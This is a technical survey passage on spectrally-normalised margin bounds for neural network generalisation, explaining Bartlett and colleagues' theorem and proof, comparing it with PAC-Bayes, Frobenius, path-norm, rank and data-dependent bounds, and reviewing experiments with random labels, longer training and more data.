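| Three layers with norms 2, 1.5 and 3 | Stable rank of each | bᵢ/sᵢ | R_A |
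|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal matrices, scaled | 100 | 100 | 4,677 |
| Rank one, all rows equally long | 1 | 10 | 468 |
| Rank one, a single nonzero row | 1 | 1 | 47 |

The rank-one networks would be useless as classifiers, because with equal entries in u the last layer gives every class the same score. But they show how much the correction can vary while the product stays at 9.

Two details of the formula cause mistakes. First, Bartlett and colleagues define bᵢ as the (2,1) norm of the transposed weight matrix, which is the sum of the weight matrix's row lengths. Some restatements, including *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, omit the transpose, and code that combines their formula with the original definition of the norm will sum column lengths instead. Second, the first version of Bartlett and colleagues' paper used the sum of the absolute values of all the entries in place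 of bᵢ. That sum is never smaller than bᵢ and can be larger by a factor of up to the square root of the number of inputs to the layer. The figures in the final paper still use the older version, although the researchers report that the alternatives they tried made a negligible difference.

### The theorem

Let n training examples come independently from one distribution, and let h be the largest number of inputs or outputs of any layer. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the following holds for every network of the given architecture and every margin γ > 0 at once:

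error on new data ≤ margin loss on the training data + Õ(‖X‖ · R_A · ln(h) / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n))

The margin loss is at most the share of training examples with margin γ or less, which counts correct predictions with small margins as errors. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, which equals √n when every input has length 1. Õ hides constants and further logarithmic factors. The last term is small, about 0.02 for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01 with the paper's constants, so the bound depends almost entirely on the term with R_A.

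Because the theorem holds for all margins γ at once, γ can be chosen after training. A larger γ shrinks the main term, but more training examples then count as errors, so the best choice depends on the whole distribution of training margins, not just the smallest.

The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of classes, although earlier analyses that handled each class score separately included a factor of its square root. It assumes that the nonlinearities map zero to zero and that the network has no bias vectors. Yi and colleagues mention the usual workaround for biases, which is to append a constant 1 to each layer's input and absorb the bias into the weight matrix. The bound then uses the norms of the enlarged matrices. For the Lipschitz constant alone, the bias cancels and should be left out of the matrix.

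### How the proof works

The proof estimates how many noticeably different sets of scores the networks can produce on the n training inputs. If there are few, the networks cannot fit arbitrary labels, so a good fit to the real labels is evidence that a network will generalise.

**Covering one layer.** A cover at distance ε is a finite list such that everything in a given set lies within ε of some item on the list. Here the set contains all the outputs that one layer can produce on the n inputs, over all weight matrices whose row lengths sum to at most b. Bartlett and colleagues bound the size of the list with an argument known as Maurey's sparsification lemma:

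1. Write the layer's output as a weighted average of very simple matrices. Each of them sends a single rescaled input coordinate, with a plus or minus sign, to a single output unit. With d inputs and m outputs there are 2dm of them, all multiplied by b‖X‖.
2. Pick k of these matrices at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and average them. The result is correct on average, and its expected squared distance from the true output is at most b²‖X‖²/k.
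3. Some pick must do at least as well as the expectation. With k = b²‖X‖²/ε² (rounded up), some average of k simple matrices therefore lies within ε of the true output.
4. There are at most (2dm)^k such averages, so the logarithm of the size of the list is at most k·ln(2dm).

The size of the layer enters only through a logarithm. With a grid over the individual weights, the logarithm of the grid's size would be proportional to the number of weights, and the bound would be as useless as classical ones that count parameters. R_A also uses the row-length sum instead of the more familiar Frobenius norm because the same argument with the Frobenius norm adds a factor for the layer's dimension.

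**Passing the cover through the network.** We replace each layer's output with the nearest item on a list and feed that item to the next layer. Layer i multiplies the error it receives by at most sᵢ, and the replacement adds a new error εᵢ. The ReLU does not increase the error. After passing through the later layers, εᵢ contributes at most εᵢ times the product of their norms to the final error.

The norms of the earlier layers matter too, because the inputs to layer i have size at most ‖X‖ times the product of those norms. The list for layer i must therefore be longer if the layers before it have large norms, and more accurate if the layers after it do. Together, these two effects give the product of all the norms except sᵢ, which is the full product divided by sᵢ. This is why R_A contains the full product and the ratios bᵢ/sᵢ.

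The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the error among the layers. If layer i may cause a share αᵢ of the total error, the logarithm of its list's length is proportional to (bᵢ/(sᵢαᵢ))². The shares must sum to 1, and the logarithms add because the number of combinations is the product of the list lengths. The sum of the logarithms is smallest when αᵢ is proportional to (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), and it is then proportional to the cube of the sum of the (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3). The bound uses the square root of this, which gives the power 3/2. Adding a fixed reference matrix Mᵢ to every item on a layer's list does not make the list longer, so only the distance of the weights from Mᵢ matters.

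The proof replaces the 0-1 error with a margin loss, which is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is γ or more, and linear in between. This loss is never smaller than the 0-1 error. It changes by at most 1/γ per unit of margin, and a shift in the scores changes the margin by at most twice the length of the shift. A cover of the scores at distance ε therefore gives a cover of the losses at distance 2ε/γ, which is how γ enters the denominator of the bound.

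**From covers to error on new data.** Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match noise. Give each training example a random sign εᵢ, either +1 or −1, find the function in the class whose values agree best with the signs, and average over all assignments of signs:

complexity = (1/n) · E[max over f of Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ)]

The complexity is 0 for a single function and 1 for a class of functions with values ±1 that can fit every labelling. A standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new data is at most the average margin loss on the training set, plus twice the complexity of the class of losses, plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

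Covers help because finite classes are easy to handle. The *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, by Telgarsky, one of the theorem's three discoverers, prove that a class of N functions with values between 0 and 1 has complexity at most √(2 ln N/n). For an infinite class, N becomes the size of a cover at distance ε, and the bound grows by ε/√n. With a single ε, the main term would shrink only like n^(−1/4).

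Dudley's entropy integral gives a tighter bound by using covers at many distances instead of one. It approximates each loss function with a coarse cover, then corrects the approximation with a cover at half the distance, then at a quarter, and so on. At distance ε, the corrections are proportional to ε in size, and the square root of the logarithm of the cover's size is proportional to 1/ε. Each round therefore adds the same amount to the bound, and the number of rounds grows like ln n. For inputs of fixed length, the bound shrinks like ln(n)/√n.

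**Allowing any norms.** The proof so far assumes limits on the norms that are fixed before training, but a trained network can have any norms. Bartlett and colleagues therefore apply the result to a grid of possible limits and margins, give each grid point a small part of the permitted failure probability δ, and use the tightest grid point that fits the trained network. This roughly doubles the constant in the main term and adds some logarithmic terms.

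### What the bound gives for the example

Suppose the three-layer orthogonal network classifies 50,000 inputs of length 1 with margins of at least 10. Then ‖X‖ is √50,000 ≈ 224, and the main term without constants and logarithms is

224 · 4,677 / (10 · 50,000) ≈ 2.1

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. The term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it to 0.1 would take about 22 million examples.

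A margin of 10 is already generous. The outputs of this network have length at most 9, so no two scores can differ by more than √2 · 9 ≈ 12.7. Even at that margin, the main term would be 1.6. Rescaling the layers cannot help, because it changes the largest possible margin and the product of the norms by the same factor. With 50,000 examples, the correction of 520/√(2n) is also too large, whatever the product of the norms.

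The constant and logarithmic factors make the bound much larger. For norm limits fixed in advance, the paper's explicit version multiplies the main term by 72 · ln(2h) · ln(n), which is about 4,100 here. The bound is then about 8,600, and reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ examples.

For the rank-one network with equal rows, the main term would fall to 0.21 without constants and logarithms if the network could reach the same margin, but it would still be about 860 with them. A claim that the bound is "non-vacuous" for some network can therefore depend entirely on leaving out these factors. Bartlett and colleagues use the bound to decide how to normalise margins before comparing networks and datasets, and do not present it as a usable numerical guarantee.

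### The lower bound and what it leaves open

An upper bound can be large because the networks really are that flexible or because the proof is wasteful. To find out how much is unavoidable, Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output and at least two units in every other layer. The class of such networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r has Rademacher complexity at least

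c · ‖X‖ · r / n

for some constant c > 0. (The paper prints this without the division by n, which its own definition of Rademacher complexity requires.)

The proof writes a linear function a·x as a deep ReLU network. The first layer produces a·x and −a·x, and the ReLU sets the negative one to zero. The middle layers pass both numbers on unchanged, since the ReLU does not affect nonnegative numbers. The last layer subtracts the second from the first, which gives a·x. The first and last layers have spectral norms √2·‖a‖ and √2 and the others have norm 1, so the product is 2‖a‖. The class of deep networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r therefore contains all linear functions with ‖a‖ up to r/2, and the complexity of this class of linear functions is well known.

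The lower bound shows that any bound covering the whole class must depend in some way on the product of norms. But it does not include the correction factor, which is 520 in the example, so it remains open whether that factor reflects a real property of the networks or only the method of proof.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is not enough on its own to bound generalisation. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, strengthened the lower bound on Rademacher complexity by a factor of √h, where h is the width, for classes in which only the spectral norms are limited. Their construction uses several outputs and, for deeper networks, a nonlinearity that does not act on each entry separately. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, objected that a large Rademacher complexity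 does not by itself mean that learning needs more data when the loss is bounded. They then showed that the amount of data needed does grow with width for ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the input dimension is high enough, the number of points that such networks can label in every possible way, with a fixed margin, grows in proportion to the width even though the spectral norms stay fixed.

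Their explanation is that a nonlinearity can undo cancellations that keep a spectral norm small. A 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are randomly 0.1 or −0.1 has a spectral norm of about 2, because the signs mostly cancel. Replacing each entry by its absolute value raises the norm to 10. Suppose a network has the random matrix as its first layer, the absolute value as its nonlinearity (two ReLUs can compute it) and 100 output weights of 0.1. Each one-hot input then produces an output of exactly 1. Without the nonlinearity, the outputs would have a typical size of at most about 0.2. The discrepancy grows with the square root of the width.

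A ReLU network therefore needs some limit beyond the spectral norms, but that limit may be weaker than the one R_A imposes. Vardi and colleagues prove that limiting the hidden layer's Frobenius norm removes the dependence on width in their setting. They also find that the spectral norm is enough for sufficiently smooth nonlinearities. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, for deep networks with a single output, limiting the spectral norms of all the layers and the Frobenius norm of only the first gives a guarantee that does not depend on width or depth. This guarantee worsens very quickly as the norms grow, so the result shows what is possible in principle but does not give a better number for the example.

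The dependence on depth looks more like an artefact of the proof. When the reference matrices are zero, every ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is at least 1, so the correction is at least L^(3/2), as Golowich and colleagues point out. With 50,000 examples, inputs of length 1 and a product of norms equal to the margin, the main term therefore reaches 1 by 37 layers, however simple the layers are. Yet depth alone need not make a network harder to learn. If every layer after the first is a single unit that multiplies its input by a positive number and applies a ReLU, the network computes ReLU(w·x) for some vector w at any depth. The amount of data it needs depends on the product of the norms but not on the number of layers, so for these networks the factor of L^(3/2) comes entirely from the proof.

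## Comparing it with other margin, norm and Lipschitz bounds

Part of the correction factor in the spectral complexity comes from the method of proof. Other proofs give different corrections or replace the spectral norm altogether. Nearly all of these bounds also add a main term to the margin loss on the training set, so we can compare their main terms.

The formulas below omit constants and logarithmic factors. L is the number of layers, h the largest width, n the number of training examples, B the largest input length and γ the margin. Layer i has spectral norm sᵢ, Frobenius norm fᵢ and stable rank rᵢ = fᵢ²/sᵢ², and P is the product s₁s₂⋯s_L. The main term of the spectral complexity bound is B·R_A/(γ√n).

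### Adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, obtained the main term

B · P · L · √h · √(r₁ + … + r_L) / (γ√n)

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error of a network whose weights are random. The bound is small if the distribution of the weights is close to a "prior" distribution fixed before training, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The proof turns this into a statement about one trained network in three steps:

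1. Suppose layer i changes by a matrix Uᵢ whose spectral norm is at most sᵢ/L. The output then moves by at most e·B·P times the sum of the ratios σ(Uᵢ)/sᵢ. In the three-layer example, where P = 9, a 1% change in every layer moves the output by at most 0.73.
2. Add Gaussian noise to every weight, as much as possible while the scores still move by less than γ/4 at least half of the time. The spectral norm of an h × h noise matrix grows like √h, which is where the factor √h comes from.
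3. With a prior centred on zero, the KL divergence is at most the sum of the squared weights divided by twice the noise variance. This brings in the Frobenius norms.

For orthogonal layers in the three-layer example, the main term of the PAC-Bayes bound is 9 · 3 · 10 · √300 / (10 · 224) ≈ 2.1, the same as the spectral complexity bound. For rank-one layers with equally long rows, both bounds give 0.21. If each rank-one layer instead has all its weight in one row, the spectral complexity bound falls to 0.02 but the PAC-Bayes bound stays at 0.21, because the Frobenius norm does not depend on how the weight is spread across units.

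Bartlett and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors, the PAC-Bayes bound never improves on their spectral complexity bound. With constants included, though, the PAC-Bayes bound can be smaller. In the example, the constants and logarithms multiply the main term by about 316 in the PAC-Bayes bound and about 4,100 in the spectral complexity bound. The products are about 660 and 8,600 respectively for orthogonal layers, and 66 and 86 for the single-row layers.

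A classical bound that counts parameters has a main term of about L·h/√n, which is 1.34 here, so for orthogonal layers it is smaller than both spectral bounds. Neyshabur and colleagues calculate that even when B·P/γ is 1, their bound improves on the classical one only if the stable rank is well below h/L, which is 33 in the example. Norm-based bounds therefore improve on parameter counting only when the weight matrices have some structure, such as low rank or many similar units.

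The noise in step 2 has the same size for every weight, although some weights barely affect the output and could take much more. Yi and colleagues let the noise vary between weights. They use a sensitivity matrix to describe how strongly the output responds to each weight, then solve for the noise that minimises the KL divergence. Assuming a particular form for this matrix, such as diagonal, low-rank or circulant, recovers several earlier bounds as special cases and gives bounds for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks that are comparable to or tighter than earlier ones.

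Neyshabur and colleagues point out that Dziugaite and Roy also used PAC-Bayes theory in 2017 and obtained non-vacuous bounds, much tighter than either spectral bound, by optimising the noise distribution numerically. These bounds apply to the randomly perturbed network, not the original one.

### Multiplying Frobenius norms

The main bound of Golowich and colleagues does not depend on width at all:

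√L · B · f₁f₂⋯f_L / (γ√n)

The proof removes ("peels") one layer at a time from the Rademacher complexity. Removing each ReLU multiplies the bound by 2, so an earlier proof of this kind ended with a factor of 2^L. Golowich and colleagues apply an exponential function before peeling and a logarithm afterwards. The factors of 2 are then inside the logarithm, where they add up to L·ln 2, and tuning the exponential reduces the depth factor to √L. With its small constants included, this factor is √(2·ln 2·L) + 1, which is about 3 for three layers.

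Since fᵢ = sᵢ√rᵢ, this bound multiplies the square roots of the stable ranks, while the PAC-Bayes bound adds the stable ranks. In the example it gives 7.0 for orthogonal layers but 0.007 for rank-one layers. If all layers have the same stable rank r, the Frobenius bound is smaller than the PAC-Bayes bound when r^((L−1)/2) is below L√h. For networks of width 100, that means r < 30 with three layers but r < 2.8 with ten. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) similarly note in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that a network whose rank-r layers have spectral norm 1 and equal non-zero singular values needs about r^L examples.

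A second bound by Golowich and colleagues removes the √L. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than P, then in a deep network at least one early layer must be close to rank one. Replacing it by a rank-one matrix hardly changes the function, and everything after that layer then depends on a single number. Such a function adds little complexity, however many layers compute it. The resulting term is

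B · f₁f₂⋯f_L · √(ln(f₁f₂⋯f_L / P)) / (γ·n^(1/4))

The second bound shrinks more slowly than the first as n grows. With 50,000 examples, it is better only for networks of more than about 224 layers, even with its logarithm set to 1. It also requires the product of the norms to stay bounded as depth grows, which Golowich and colleagues call "quite restrictive in practice". If every Frobenius norm is at least 2, the product is at least 2^L. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) refines the first bound by using both the spectral and Frobenius norms of each layer. The refined bound is never worse, and it does not depend on depth unless the two norms nearly coincide in almost all of the initial layers.

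### Summing over paths

All the measures so far handle the layers separately. The path norm follows complete routes through the network instead. For every route from an input to an output, multiply the absolute values of the weights along it, then add up the results. A network can have an astronomical number of paths, but one forward pass is enough to compute the sum: replace every weight by its absolute value, set all inputs to 1 and add the outputs. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, show that this also works with skip connections, and with max-pooling if the identity replaces the maximum during the computation. Their main term for a path norm Φ is

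√L · B∞ · Φ / (γ√n)

where B∞ is the largest absolute value of any input entry, or 1 if that is larger. The proof first rescales the network so that the incoming weights of every unit have a standard size, and then peels off the units with the exponential trick.

The path norm is invariant to more rescalings of the weights than the spectral measures are. Suppose two consecutive layers are identity matrices, and we multiply one hidden unit's incoming weights by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. The function and the path norm do not change, but the product of the spectral norms rises from 1 to 100. The path norm also depends on how the layers' weights align. If the first layer feeds only one hidden unit and the second takes input only from another, the network outputs zero and the path norm is zero, however large the weights are.

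The path norm's weakness is that its absolute values remove all cancellation between positive and negative weights. Gonon and colleagues computed a path norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, but their bound is informative only when the path norm is below about 10. Pruning, which sets small weights to zero, reduced it to about 10¹⁷ after 19 rounds. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks had better test accuracy than the original. For a single output, the path norm never exceeds the corresponding product of layer norms (each layer's largest absolute row sum). At least one of this network's 1,000 outputs has a path norm above 10²⁷, so that product is also far too large.

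*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to bound how far the output moves when the weights change. Step 1 of the PAC-Bayes proof bounds this movement with spectral norms, but only for feedforward networks. The path-metric bound also covers ResNets and does not change under rescaling.

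### Counting directions or connections

Two recent bounds reduce the role of the product P. Ledent and colleagues measure each layer by the sum of the p-th powers of its singular values, for a number p between 0 and 2. As p approaches 0, every non-zero singular value counts as 1 and the sum becomes the rank. In this limit the main term is

√(L · Σᵢ rank(Wᵢ) · (hᵢ + hᵢ₋₁) / n)

where hᵢ₋₁ and hᵢ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of layer i. P and the margin enter only through logarithms. For larger p, small singular values count for less, but P returns with the exponent p/(p + 2). At p = 1, for example, a product of a million contributes a factor of 100. The proof counts the parameters needed for a few large singular values and handles the many small ones with a norm argument. The user can choose p separately for each layer after training, which makes the bound useful for matrices that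 are only approximately low-rank.

Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, do the same with individual weights. They split each matrix into a few large entries and many small ones, and in the limit of small p the main term becomes

√(L · (number of non-zero weights) / n)

The table compares the bounds on four versions of the three-layer example, all with spectral norms of 2, 1.5 and 3. The dense orthogonal layers have entries of equal size and mixed signs. The first rank-one version has all entries equal, and the second has one non-zero row of equal entries. The rank-one networks could not reach a margin of 10, so their figures show only how each formula responds to the weights.

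| Layers | Spectral complexity | PAC-Bayes | Frobenius | Path norm | Rank | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, dense | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 697 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Multiples of the identity | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| Rank one, dense | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.007 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| Rank one, single row | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The spectral norms are the same in every row, so the differences come from the other quantities. The Frobenius norm depends on the number of directions a layer uses, and the sum of row lengths also depends on the number of units that share the weight. The path norm depends on how the weights spread over paths, so it is the same for the identity layers as for the dense rank-one layers. The dense rank-one layers have more non-zero weights than the identity layers but lower rank, so counting non-zero weights and counting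 rank order the two cases differently.

### Favouring full-rank weights

Low rank cannot be the whole explanation of generalisation, since networks with high-rank weights also generalise well. Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2023), in *Koopman-based generalization bound*, cite experiments to this effect and derive a bound that favours full-rank matrices. A Koopman operator takes a function and composes it with a layer. A network is then a product of such operators applied to its final function, and the norms of the operators limit its Rademacher complexity. Each weight matrix enters through a change of variables, which puts its determinant in the denominator. For an invertible h × h layer with singular values η₁ ≥ … ≥ η_h, the factor is

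η₁^α · √(η₁/η₁) · √(η₁/η₂) ⋯ √(η₁/η_h)

Here α is a positive number that depends on how smooth the functions are assumed to be. The factor is 1 for an orthogonal matrix of any width, but a 100 × 100 orthogonal matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10, and its row lengths sum to 100.

The bound grows very quickly as the singular values spread out. If half of the 100 singular values are 1 and half are 0.5, the factor is 2²⁵, about 34 million, while the Frobenius norm is only 7.9. For a rank-one matrix the determinant is zero and the factor is infinite, so a separate version of the theorem covers matrices that map some directions to zero. The theorem also requires smooth, invertible nonlinearities, which excludes ReLU, and the required smoothness increases with the width. Hashimoto and colleagues leave a tight estimate of the nonlinearities' contribution to future work. A value of the bound for the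 three-layer example would therefore mean little.

The low-rank and full-rank bounds can both hold, because each is only an upper limit. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest combining them by applying their own factor to the early layers and an existing bound to the later ones, since earlier experiments found that weight matrices tend to have high rank near the input and low rank near the output.

### Measuring layers on the data

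The product P allows for the worst possible input at every layer, but the training examples may never come close to that case. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, replace P by two quantities measured on the training set. One is t, the largest length of any training input or hidden layer's output. The other is κ, the largest spectral norm of any interlayer Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one layer's output with respect to an earlier layer's. Their simplified main term, for networks that classify every training example correctly with margin γ, is

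[(κ/γ + L³κ²) · t · (1 + Σ bᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2) + L²κ · (1 + Σ aᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2)] / √n

where bᵢ is the sum of the row lengths of layer i and aᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

A covering argument needs limits on layer sizes and Jacobians that hold for all inputs, not just the training examples. Wei and Ma meet this requirement by changing the loss. They subtract 1 from it, multiply the result by factors that equal 1 while every layer size and Jacobian is within its limit and fall to 0 at twice the limit, and then add 1 back. The limits come from the training set, so the new loss equals the old one there. Elsewhere it is never smaller than the old loss, and it equals 1, the largest possible loss, wherever a layer size or Jacobian is at least twice its limit. The new loss is therefore well behaved on all inputs, and a cover of moderate size exists.

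The bound is smaller than the spectral ones when a network is deep and P is far larger than κ and t. Wei and Ma report that P is usually that much larger in practice. The bound grows polynomially with depth when κ and t stay small. The lower bounds showing that P is unavoidable do not apply, because they concern classes limited only by norms. For a shallow network with a small P, the bound offers little improvement. If κ is 9 in the three-layer example, the term L³κ² is 2,187 and does not shrink as the margin grows. The full theorem uses all the Jacobians separately and is tighter. It requires smooth nonlinearities, and an earlier bound for ReLU networks needed the inputs to every ReLU to stay away from zero, which does not happen in practice.

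*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) identifies another source of looseness. It derives a spectral-norm bound by weakening a finer one, replacing terms of the form ln(1 + x) with x. When x is 1,000, the logarithm is only 6.9. In one family of examples with a parameter t, the finer bound shrinks like √t·e^(−2t) and the spectral one like e^(−t). This compares two upper bounds, so it does not show that the actual generalisation gap shrinks as fast. For language models, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) replaces norm limits fixed in advance with spectral quantities that the user can evaluate and optimise after training.

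### Adapting the bounds to convolution

A convolution applied to a whole image is a very large matrix, which makes the width factor √h in the PAC-Bayes bound large. *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (Pitas, Loukas and colleagues, 2019) replaces L√h with a sum over layers. A convolutional layer with q × q windows and c output channels contributes q√c, and a fully connected layer contributes the square root of its number of non-zero weights. For 3 × 3 windows, 64 channels and a 32 × 32 image, q√c is 24, while √h is 256. The proof is the PAC-Bayes one, but it adds noise to the filter weights instead of the full matrix. The bound is still vacuous by several orders of magnitude for trained networks.

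Pitas and colleagues also derived a bound for locally connected layers, which use small windows as convolutions do but have different weights at every position. Apart from logarithmic factors, it has the same form as the bound for convolutions. The convolutional bound therefore reflects the benefit of small windows but not of weight sharing, which makes convolutions respond in the same way to a shifted image.

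They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three training sets of 10,000 images. One contained only distinct images. The other two contained 5,000 distinct images and 5,000 randomly shifted or elastically deformed copies, and their test sets had the same composition. At the same ratio of spectral complexity to margin, the generalisation gap was smaller on the sets with copies, and smallest for the shifted images. Replacing the Frobenius norm with the sum of row lengths gave consistent results.

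Nong and Ledent also give a convolutional version of their bound, which accounts for weight sharing by counting each shared weight once.

### Choosing a bound

No bound in this section is the smallest for every network, but a user can compute several and report the smallest. If each of k bounds holds with probability 1 − δ/k, then all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Since δ enters only through a logarithm, using δ/k in place of δ barely loosens each bound.

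All the bounds depend on the size of the inputs, and all except the Koopman bound use the margins directly. The third column of the table shows whether rescaling the layers relative to each other leaves the quantity unchanged when any reference matrices are set to zero. The fourth shows whether the bound requires running the training data through the network for anything beyond the margins.

| Bound | Quantity | Unchanged by layer rescaling | Needs more data than margins | Explicit width and depth |
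|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | Spectral norms, row lengths | Yes | No | Logarithm of width; at least L^(3/2) |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Spectral norms, stable ranks | Yes | No | √h; at least L^(3/2) |
| Yi and colleagues | Weights and output sensitivity | Depends on the assumed structure | No | Depends on the assumed structure |
| Golowich and colleagues | Product of Frobenius norms | Yes | No | No width; √L, or no depth but a slower rate in n |
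| Gonon and colleagues | Path norm | Yes, even for single units | No | Logarithm of input and output size; √L |
| Ledent and colleagues | Singular values, down to rank | Yes | No | √(width × rank); L |
| Nong and Ledent | Weights, down to non-zero count | Yes | Only in one version | √(L × non-zero weights) |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Spectral norms and determinants | No | No | None for orthogonal layers; otherwise up to exponential |
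| Wei and Ma | Layer sizes, Jacobians, row lengths | No | Yes | Logarithm of width; polynomial in L |
| Pitas and colleagues | Spectral norms, stable ranks | Yes | No | Window size × √channels, summed over layers |

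## Testing the measure with random labels, longer training and more data

A bound that is too large to serve as a guarantee can still be useful if it rises and falls with the test error. To check whether the spectral measure does this, researchers have kept the architecture fixed and changed the labels, the length of training or the number of examples. A good measure should be larger for random labels than for true ones, stop growing when the test error levels off, and give a lower bound when there are more examples. The spectral measure separates random from true labels well, but it keeps growing with longer training unless we divide it by the margin, and the bound often rises with more examples.

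### Random labels

Bartlett and colleagues repeated Zhang and colleagues' comparison of true and random labels on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an image classifier with convolutional and fully connected layers. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a few examples, with a step size of 0.01. They used no weight decay, batch normalisation or other regularisation, and kept the settings the same in every run.

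The generalisation gap was about 0.3 with the true labels and 0.9 with random ones. The product of the layers' spectral norms followed the gap closely and was larger for random labels, but the Euclidean norm of all the weights did not follow the gap.

Random labels need a larger product of spectral norms because they often assign nearby images to different classes. Suppose two training images with different labels lie a distance r apart, and the network classifies both with a margin of at least γ. The difference between the scores of the two classes must then change by at least 2γ from one image to the other. A network with Lipschitz constant L can change this difference by at most √2·L·r, so L/γ is at least √2/r. The product of spectral norms is at least L, so the product divided by γ is also at least √2/r. Close neighbours often share the same true label, in which case this bound does not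 apply, but with random labels in ten classes their labels differ 90% of the time.

Bartlett and colleagues also compared whole distributions of margins. They divided each training example's margin by R_A·‖X‖/n, where R_A is the spectral complexity, ‖X‖ the overall size of the inputs and n the number of examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this normalised margin is the reciprocal of the main term in their theorem when γ is set to that example's margin. A distribution further to the right therefore gives a smaller bound.

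Before this division, the margins for true and random labels looked similar. Afterwards, the distributions separated as follows:

- MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that most methods classify with about 1% error, lay far to the right of CIFAR-10.
- CIFAR-10 with random labels lay to the left of CIFAR-10 with true labels, and MNIST with random labels lay slightly further left.
- CIFAR-100 lay almost as far left as CIFAR-10 with random labels.
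- Random images, drawn to match the means and covariances of the CIFAR-10 images, lay further left than random labels.

The order mostly agrees with the difficulty of the tasks. The position of CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret, because a network trained on it, unlike one trained on random labels, learns something that applies to new images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain different images and classes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the labels. Bartlett and colleagues incorrectly describe CIFAR-100 as the same images as CIFAR-10 with finer labels.

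### Longer training

In the AlexNet runs, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow. With two classes, an example with margin m has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.0067 for a margin of 5 and 0.000045 for a margin of 10. Even after the network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss by scaling up its weights. This makes all its scores larger, which increases both the margins and the product of spectral norms.

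Dividing by the margin removes this growth. Bartlett and colleagues found that the ratio of the product to the margin fell during training, and that the distributions of normalised margins after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 epochs converged. Linear classifiers behave similarly. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri, 2025) cites a proof that, when a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weight vector towards the direction with the largest margin while its length keeps growing.

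The product alone therefore partly measures how long a network has trained. The products of two networks are comparable only if each is divided by its network's margin, or if both networks stopped training at the same margin.

### More data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how the bounds depend on the number of training examples. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step. They stopped every run when the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10.

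The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as many examples, the test error would be 3.3 times smaller, but the bounds would be at least 6.6 times larger. Even a bound based on the number of parameters does better here, because it falls in proportion to n^(−1/2).

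The main term contains the product divided by √n, which accounts for an exponent of about 0.5. The remaining 0.18 comes from the correction factor. This factor depends on how far training moves the weights, because Nagarajan and Kolter used the initial random weights as reference matrices. That distance grew at least as fast as n^0.4.

Other choices of reference matrix are unlikely to help. Two networks that started from the same weights but trained on different random samples also ended up further apart as n grew, so no fixed reference could stay close to both. Even when two networks trained on the same examples in different orders, the distance between them grew as fast as their distance from the starting point.

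The bounds behaved better in some settings than in others:

| Setting | Bounds change as | Test error changes as |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, one example per step | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| Same networks, median margin as γ | n^0.48 | n^(−0.43) |
| Width 128 | n^0.94 | not reported |
| Width 2,000 | n^0.79 | not reported |
| 32 examples per step | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.07) | n^(−0.35) |

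Using the median margin as γ improves the exponent because that margin grew like n^0.2. But half of the training examples then count as errors, so the bound on the error is above 50% however small the main term is. For one bound, the last row omits a term that depends only on width and n.

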